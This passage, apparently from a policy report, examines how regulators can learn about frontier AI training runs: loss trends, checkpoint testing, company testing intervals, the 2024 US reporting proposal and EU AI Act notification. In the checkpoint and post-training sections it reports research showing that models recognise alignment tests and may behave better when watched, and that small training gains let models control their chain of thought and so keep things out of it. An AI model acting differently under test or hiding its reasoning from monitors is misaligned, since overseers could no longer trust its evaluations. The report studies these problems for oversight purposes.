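METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one. If the trend means what it appears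 to mean, a regulator would want this kind of warning from an early filing.

OpenAI's jump may not mean that AI is speeding up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the jump fits what people outside the company already knew. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and caught up on unused compute. Much of the acceleration would therefore come from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. If AI were speeding up AI research instead, the fast rate could continue or increase, and the regulator would have far less time.

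The measurement has weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. It notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, though it doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. A regulator should want this too, because it would help separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods, which loss figures alone cannot do. With the invented b of 0.05, moving from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 by compute alone would take about 9,000 times as much compute if the floor L0 is 0.50, but about 280 times as much if it is 0.30. Nobody outside the company can choose between those floors, and Cornelißen reports that nobody knows how low the loss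 can go. A developer's filing should therefore include the compute for each loss figure and the curve that the developer fitted.

Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has probably also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so a regulator could not compare their numbers directly. It could follow each company's trend or ask all the companies to use the same test set.

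### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress, so a regulator who watched only loss would have missed much of that progress. By Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the chart, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

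Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly capability rises without a change in loss among models whose developers publish the weights. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, about half of the progress would not appear in a pretraining report.

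The opposite mismatch has appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss started falling much faster, but two general capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change in trend at that time. In a rough research note, METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that improvement in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely moves. This explanation may well turn out to be wrong. For now, loss and test scores are partly independent measurements, so an official would need both.

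### Testing a checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint avoids some of these problems, but the result can seriously understate what the finished model will do.

The most obvious gap in a developer's knowledge during a run is how the remaining training will change the model. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining often cannot follow instructions reliably, so it may fail a hacking task even if it has most of the knowledge needed. Developers also tend to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end of pretraining, which usually improves the model quickly. They can partly account for these changes by giving a copy of the checkpoint a short version of the remaining training before testing it. Reinforcement learning is harder to imitate with little compute, and the difference in capability between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much it can add.

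A model is also much more useful to an attacker if it can run code, search the web and try again than if it can only answer once. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, and the attacker can tell when it has succeeded, 100 independent attempts will work at least once about 87% of the time, but a test that allowed one attempt would give a score of 2%. Bengio and colleagues also report especially large gains on complex reasoning tasks when models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering.

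The last difficulty is that models can recognise tests. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, in METR's *Notes* (2026), used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A good result is therefore only weak evidence of alignment, though a bad result is almost as worrying as it would be if models couldn't recognise tests.

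Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding test. A high score on a checkpoint is best treated as a reason to investigate further. A low score is reassuring mainly when the developer's earlier models show how much scores typically rise between that stage and release.

### How often developers test

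Several companies' safety frameworks have set intervals for these tests, usually measured in "effective compute", which adjusts raw FLOP for improvements in training methods, so a more efficient run counts as a larger one. The best-known intervals come from early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

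| Framework | Growth in effective compute that makes a test due | Time that makes a test due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of improvements after pretraining |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None fixed | None fixed |

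When a developer schedules tests by increases in training compute, the longest gap between tests comes at the end of the run, when the model is most capable. In a 90-day run at a steady speed, a developer that tests at every fourfold increase could test on day 23 and not again until day 90. With a sixfold interval, the gap would run from day 15 to day 90, and even a twofold interval would leave the second half of the run without a test. Adding a three-month limit between tests hardly helps, because the run lasts about three months.

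OpenAI's 2025 version instead applies when certain events occur, such as when the company plans to release a frontier model or when an agent for internal use substantially advances what its models can do. An event is easier to connect to a decision, but the developer has to judge whether an advance is substantial. Under Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, the company publishes risk reports every three to six months. At that pace, a model could go from pretraining to wide internal use between two reports.

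Developers often revise their frameworks, so if a law only required them to follow their own intervals, its requirements would change whenever they changed those intervals. It would be safer for the law to name a few fixed points, such as the end of pretraining and just before staff get access, and let developers add more in their frameworks.

### During post-training

The developer knows how much compute it uses for reinforcement learning about as accurately as it knows its pretraining compute. The amounts have become large. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* judged that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in scale for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. Scaling laws don't predict particular abilities from this compute as reliably as they predict loss, so a regulator can use the figure mainly to judge how much the model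 may have changed since its last test.

Task performance is more informative, and developers measure it repeatedly at this stage. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cornelißen reports that it was doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026. If that continued, the time horizon of the best models would grow nearly fivefold in the eight months that GPT-6 Astra seems to have taken from start to release. A threshold that seemed hard to meet when a run began could therefore be easy to meet by the end.

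The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR has its own doubts about the measurements, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

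*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) reports that time horizons inferred from benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company and 41 times longer than Google's. Benchmark tasks are well defined and come with a clear way to check the answer, while research at a company is full of unclear goals and missing information. Which figure a regulator should prefer depends on the danger. The benchmark figure is more relevant to breaking into a computer, because the attacker can see whether it worked, while the internal figure is more relevant to running a research project.

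Tests of dangerous abilities lead most directly to a decision, namely whether the model needs more safeguards before anyone uses it, but they rarely give a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A form with only a yes-or-no box for whether the model had crossed a dangerous level could not record this uncertainty, which is what led the companies to add the safeguards.

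A little extra training late in a run can also change a model's behaviour. Many developers watch for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR gave four models a small amount of additional training in following instructions about that reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, the models then controlled their reasoning as instructed in 8.8% of cases, up from 2.9%. That is still low, but a model that can control its reasoning may be able to keep things out of it. A regulator who had approved a monitoring plan based on an earlier checkpoint would want to know about such a change, even though it took almost no compute.

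### During internal use

Once staff are using the model, the developer can observe how it behaves in ordinary work. The developer knows who has access, what the model may do without approval and how often someone has to stop it. Records of this work are less likely to be distorted by the model recognising that it is being tested. They could inform decisions about access, such as whether the model may run for days unattended or interact with the systems that train its successor.

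The share of research done by AI is much harder to measure, though companies now try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much staff use agents, what that use costs relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September 2026. Agents therefore accounted for about three-quarters of all workdays. This does not show that AI did three-quarters of the research, because an agent's day spent on a failed experiment counts as much as one that produces a discovery.

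Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher can do. That estimate relies on a good deal of modelling, and other assumptions would give a different answer. A regulator would do better to ask for the same few measures every quarter and look for sudden changes than to ask for a single percentage.

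Even close access to a developer's evidence may leave its meaning uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was accelerating research at the company. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government with the right legal powers could read that evidence, but it would face the same difficulty as METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

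## The US quarterly reporting rule proposed in 2024

From January 2024 to January 2025, the US government required some AI developers to tell it about very large training runs, including planned ones. The Commerce Department gathered the first reports through a survey, then proposed a rule that would have required them every quarter. The rule never took effect, but its text is detailed enough to work out when the department would have learned of a run and how far it could have progressed by then.

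### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one (Federal Register, 2023). The term meant a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of weights, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

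A company cannot apply that definition before training, so the order also set numerical thresholds that would apply until Commerce wrote its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second, with machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

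Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for legal authority. The Act lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Using it avoided waiting for Congress, but Commerce then had to justify safety reports as a matter of military supply. The department later argued that defence contractors would need advanced AI models and could not use ones that were unreliable or easy to hack. It also wanted to prepare contractors for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons. Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, gave a simpler reason in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

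### The 2024 survey

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. Describing the survey at Stanford University that day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model, and share their safety data. She did not say what the government might do with the information, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024).

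Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that the reports were now compulsory. The companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests, but Boak reported that no common standard existed yet. Officials could not assume that two companies' results came from equally hard tests.

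The fullest official account of companies' responses is one sentence in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department said companies had reported their plans to train powerful models, the large computing clusters they had, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. It named no company and gave no numbers.

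The Commerce Department mentioned that its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had begun testing new models before release under agreements with two leading developers. Reports of planned training runs would have helped the institute schedule those tests. But the department did not link the reports to the testing, and the agreements alone may have been enough for scheduling.

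### The terms of the proposed rule

Under the existing regulations, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains, nobody had to report until BIS issued a survey. The proposal, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have made reporting automatic for anyone who engaged in either of two activities, or planned to within six months:

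- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 Gbit/s

People easily confuse total operations with operations per second. The Stanford article, for example, gave the training-run threshold in operations per second. A cluster that fast would be a million times as powerful as one at the rule's cluster threshold.

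BIS raised the order's threshold for networking speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). BIS also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a developer could not have avoided the rule by splitting a fast, well-connected cluster between two sites. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

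The proposal also changed, perhaps by accident, how compute was counted. The order counted all the compute used to train a model, while the proposal counted the compute in a training run, which it defined as "any process" by which a model learns from data. This definition covered both pretraining and reinforcement learning but left open whether a developer had to add them together. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but neither stage would be reportable if each counted as a separate run.

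The table sets out the procedure.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Email a notice of reportable activities, including plans for the next six months | Company | January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 |
| Send detailed questions | BIS | None |
| Answer the questions | Company | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | Company | 14 days after BIS points it out |
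| Answer follow-up questions that clarify earlier answers | Company | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Affirm that there is nothing to report | Company | Each quarterly date for the next seven quarters |

Because of the affirmations, a company with one reportable run would have kept filing for almost two years. This would have taken little effort, since an affirmation was only a short email, and it would have made a missing report easy to notice. NIH had no similar arrangement with EcoHealth.

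The questions had to address four topics:

- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security of the training process
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

A developer could have addressed much of the first two topics before training started. The third referred to the performance of a "developed" model, which seems to mean a finished one, so a worrying result from a checkpoint might have been covered only by the fourth. The proposal also did not require any particular test, so a company that did little testing would have had few results to report.

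### A run between two filing dates

A cluster exactly at the threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the time it needs to reach the threshold for a training run is

10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 10^20) = 2,500,000 seconds,

or about 29 days. The filing dates were 90 to 92 days apart, so a developer could have started and finished a reportable run between two of them. A cluster ten times as powerful could have done it in under three days.

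The six-month planning window would have covered much of this gap. Because notices were due every three months and each covered the next six, a run planned early enough would have appeared in a notice three to six months before it began. It would usually have appeared in the following notice too, where the developer could correct the dates. This would have given regulators good warning, and better warning than a duty to report only when training starts.

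The window would not have helped with late decisions. If a developer decided on April 16 to start a run on April 20, the cluster in the example would reach 10^26 operations around May 19. The first notice would be due 57 days later, on July 15. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would not be due until August 14.

Developers rarely assemble a frontier run in four days, so a more likely problem is a run that grows beyond its planned size. A developer might plan to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and then continue because the model was improving faster than expected. On the same cluster, the run would cross the threshold in less than six more days. The proposal did not require developers to update a notice between quarterly dates, so BIS might not have heard about the longer run for three months, even though officials would particularly want to know about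 an unexpectedly capable model.

A company could give notice on time and still answer BIS's questions too late for BIS to act during the run. If it reported on April 15 a run starting the next day, and BIS sent its questions at once, the company could answer on May 15, just as a 29-day run was ending. One round of corrections and one of clarifications could take until June 5, not counting BIS's reading time. In a 90-day run, the first answers would arrive about a third of the way through, which leaves time to act on them.

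### A short notice, then questions

The two-step procedure resembles merger review, where a short first filing may lead to a second request, except that BIS would have sent questions to every company that reported an activity. This would have been manageable because BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

A company could write the first notice very quickly, so it had no good excuse for being late. BIS could then ask each company about whatever mattered in its case, such as how one developer protected its weights or why another's training data included virus sequences. BIS could also change its questions every quarter as models changed, whereas the FTC had to adopt a new regulation to change its merger form, and a court then struck that regulation down.

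This flexibility meant companies could not know exactly what records to keep. BIS could have reduced the problem by publishing standard questions and adding others only when a notice gave it a reason to.

The other weakness was that BIS had no deadline for sending questions and no duty to act on the answers. Developers did not have to wait for the questions or any action before training. The proposal said BIS would use the information to consider whether to stimulate the development of particular models, which models were secure enough for defence work, and whether the government needed to counteract dangerous capabilities or prevent theft. The first two are mostly decisions about industrial policy and procurement, which officials can make over months or years. A quarterly report suits those decisions fairly well, but it is much less suited to deciding whether a particular training run should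 continue.

### Comments on the burden

The public had until October 11, 2024, to comment, and industry groups focused on how often companies would have to file. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. CCIA (2024), an association of computer and communications companies, wanted reports once or twice a year.

Annual notices would have undone much of the benefit of the six-month window. A run that started more than six months after one notice would first have appeared in the next, when it was already under way or finished. BIS could have asked for twelve months of plans, but plans that far ahead are less reliable. CCIA's other option, two notices a year, would have covered every start date, though some runs would have begun only days after the notice that mentioned them.

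The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that complying with the rule would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce divided this by 15 companies and concluded that BIS expected each to spend at most 333 hours. But 333 hours is the minimum average, because splitting the same total among fewer companies would mean more hours for each. Five companies, for example, would average 1,000 hours. After surveying its members, the Chamber also reported that the estimate was too low because technical experts would have to spend a lot of time on the answers.

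The members may well be right about that, but even if the estimate is far too low, the rule would not be expensive. At the $583 an hour used earlier for merger filings, 5,000 hours would cost about $2.9 million a year. If the true figure were ten times as high, companies training frontier models would together pay $29 million a year, which is still small compared with training runs that each cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By comparison, the old merger form, at 37 hours for each of 3,851 filings, takes about 142,000 hours a year. Freshfields' *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024) also expected no significant cost for established AI companies. The law firm was more concerned that the reports might become the basis for new export controls.

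### Secrecy, scope and legal authority

BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing what companies submit, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This is strong protection against publication, but not against hacking. CCIA asked for safeguards, and using email for the first notice does look careless, since even a short message could reveal when and where a company planned to train its next model. BIS could still have specified a more secure method for the detailed answers.

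The fourth topic, which Freshfields called a "catch-all", made the scope of the questions hard to predict. The proposal also allowed BIS to ask questions outside the four topics. CCIA wanted a more tailored process. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to the use of compute thresholds. In January, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had raised a related difficulty, telling the Stanford article's reporter that a model could be dangerous without crossing a compute threshold.

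Supporters of the rule thought it required too little information. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended that each company's first notice summarise its past runs and existing safeguards as well as the latest quarter and future plans. Companies that had answered the January survey had already supplied some of this history, but others had not. Officials need it because, without earlier models' test scores, they cannot tell whether a new score is a normal improvement or a sudden jump.

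Chaudhry also asked that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them, which would have closed the most serious gap between filing dates. But he defined these as capabilities that the company would not reasonably have expected from its planned activities, and people had interpreted a similar phrase, "reasonably anticipated", differently under the 2017 framework for pathogen research. A company with vague expectations could claim that nothing had surprised it. The duty would work better if the company had to write down its expectations first.

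His other proposals concerned the reliability of the reports. Companies usually report average test results, which can hide a rare but dangerous success, so he wanted BIS to get the raw data, including results the testers had discarded as anomalies. He also wanted to know the testers' expertise and financial ties, because a clean result from someone who knows little about biology is weak evidence that a model is safe. With at most 15 companies filing, BIS could probably have handled the extra material if it had hired people who understood it.

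Chaudhry also wanted employees to have a confidential way to contact BIS. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties. Either channel would have let BIS learn of a training run or test result that a company had left out of its report. Mondaq noted that a company that failed to file could be compelled to produce the information or be criminally prosecuted, but BIS would first have had to discover the omission.

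Nobody tested the rule's legal basis in court. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have removed any doubt about whether a defence-supply law could support a permanent system of safety reports. That law, the Defense Production Act, allows the president to demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". This is looser than the "necessary and appropriate" standard under which the FTC lost in court over its longer merger form, so Commerce would have had a better chance of defending its rule. A challenger could still have argued that red-team results have little to do with whether industry can supply the armed forces.

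### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025 (US Code note, reproduced by CustomsMobile), 101 days after the comment period closed. The administration explained later that year in its AI Action Plan that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). This is mainly an objection to what the order might have led to. Freshfields had made a similar prediction about the reporting rule in 2024, when it wrote that the reports would have little direct effect on established companies but could lay the foundation for rules that did.

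Companies have no duty to file reports under the proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Commerce does not appear to have published a final rule or a notice withdrawing the proposal. Revoking the executive order did not change the Defense Production Act, but the proposal cites that order as part of its authority, so Commerce would need to rewrite the proposal before using it.

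No public evaluation of the 2024 reports seems to exist. Outsiders do not know how many companies answered the survey, whether any of them reported a run above 10^26 operations before it began, or whether any answer changed what an official did. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the survey may have produced very few reports of runs above it.

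A journalist filed a freedom-of-information request, *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024), for the reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had submitted one. The request's public page gives a due date of August 20, 2024, but still lists it as awaiting a response and shows no released records. Holmes sent the request to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a different part of the Commerce Department from BIS, so it may have reached the wrong office. The secrecy rule would probably have kept most of the contents private in any case.

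Commerce could have published some figures without exposing anyone's plans. For example, it could have released a one-page count of reports, similar to the merger agencies' yearly count, that included how many BIS passed to the AI Safety Institute or another agency.

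## Notification under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, EU law has required companies that train a large enough model for the European market to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, usually before training ends. The Commission's AI Office handles these notices. The notices contain very little information, and the AI Office learns most of what it knows about a model's risks from other documents, some of which may not arrive until the day of release.

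### When the duty arises

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a separate category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are broadly capable models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American proposal.

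The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, requires the company to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore arise during training or even before it. *Recital 112* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a developer has to plan a run and allocate the chips in advance, so it can know before training is complete whether the model will cross the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office prepare for the model's release. According to the recital, this is especially important for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because the rules are harder to enforce once anyone can download them.

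The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a procedure for this. The developer should estimate the total compute before starting the large pretraining run and, if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold or is going to. So a developer that extends a run past the threshold because the model is improving quickly has two weeks to report it, rather than waiting for a quarterly date.

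In practice, regulators have to rely mostly on the estimate for warning, because the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days. A company that made its estimate the day before such a run began could file almost two weeks into training and still meet the two-week deadline, although the requirement to notify "without delay" should discourage that.

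The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Counting the compute

Unlike the proposed American rule, the EU rule is clear that the developer adds up compute across the stages of training. The developer generally counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and leave out.

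| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that updates the model's weights | Tests of the model, including red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including any the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns (distillation) |
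| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning |

Suppose a developer plans to use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer has to file a notification, even though no single stage reaches the 10^25 threshold. Another 5 × 10^24 used for failed experiments would not count toward the total.

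The distillation exclusion is more debatable. A small model can learn a great deal from the outputs of a much larger one, but the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the small model's total. If the larger model was above the threshold and the developer released it in Europe, the Commission should at least know about it. That is less certain if the developer kept the larger model for internal use.

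A developer can calculate the total from its chips, using the formula given earlier, or from the model's architecture. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. That is a reasonable allowance before a run, but it leaves uncertainty near the threshold. A developer that estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might actually use 1.17 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold, so it has to keep checking the total.

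### One pretraining run, one model

The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run. Anything the same developer later builds on that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. In the Commission's view, the duties to assess risk and protect the model therefore apply during training as well as after it.

The European Commission accepts in its FAQ that a release with a new name may not be a new model under the Act. A developer could therefore take a pretrained model it had already notified, greatly improve it through reinforcement learning and sell it under a new name, apparently without having to notify again under Article 52. The improvement could be as large as the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The developer would still have to reassess the risks, so the AI Office might learn of the improvement another way, but probably later.

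The same definition can delay compliance. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission says this grace period may still cover new releases. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it covers a particular release, because companies rarely disclose which pretraining run a product came from.

### Two facts about compute

According to the guidelines, the notice should, in particular, give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer arrived at the estimate, including any approximations.

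Neither describes a risk. The guidelines do not ask the developer to state what the model will be able to do, when training will end, where the cluster is, how well the company protects the weights or which tests it plans. As information for making decisions, the notice mainly tells the AI Office that a run exists and whom to call. That is useful because the Commission says it encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, and the notice takes almost no effort, since a developer could write it in a paragraph. But the AI Office can't use it to distinguish an ordinary run from a worrying one.

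Article 52 lets a developer argue in its notice that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. A developer that does so is expected to supply much more information. The guidelines say it should include actual or forecast test scores, and strongly advise it to add the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training methods and expected use of tools. This is much of what an official would want to know about every large run, but a developer that accepts the classification does not have to include any of it in the notice.

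A developer that argues its model does not pose systemic risk bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safeguards do not support the argument, because a model that needs them still poses a risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, it no longer classifies the model as one with systemic risk, but the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

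The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk without a notice from the developer. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model's compute is below the threshold. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a developer failed to report a model that had crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer, but it first has to find out about the model, which is difficult before release.

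### What the Code of Practice adds

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* supplies most of the missing information. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code in 2025 to give companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A signatory must write a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces risks. The framework defines levels of risk, lists the safeguards each level requires, and estimates when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. That estimate could be more useful to the AI Office than anything in the Article 52 notice, because it would help officials plan ahead.

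During development, the signatory must also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. They can leave the same late gaps as the companies' own testing intervals, but the AI Office can read the justification and object.

Before release, the company has to complete a full risk assessment and write a model report. The report covers the model's capabilities, the test results, the safeguards, any outside evaluations and the company's reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

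| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross the threshold |
| Framework | Within five working days of the company confirming it, which must happen within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release |
| Results of tests during development | No separate deadline |
| Model report | By the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report |
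| Updated model report | Within five working days of an update, and generally at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
| First report of a serious incident | Between 2 and 15 days after the company learns that the model was involved, depending on the harm |

Only the notice and the framework are sure to arrive before release, though an incident report may also arrive by then if something goes wrong. A company can reuse an existing framework, so the AI Office may learn nothing new from it about the model in training. The model report is most likely to change an official's mind, but the company can send it on the day the model goes on sale, possibly long after staff began using the model.

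A company is free to share more information sooner. The Commission says it expects "proactive reporting", and a developer that wants a smooth launch has some reason to comply, but this depends on the developer's willingness. In May 2026, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that European governments and banks could not test Mythos, although OpenAI had just shared its own most advanced cyber model with EU authorities. Anthropic has since offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access.

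Companies may refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Under the guidelines, a company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the company is doing. Signing can also count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine.

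### Confidentiality, powers and fines

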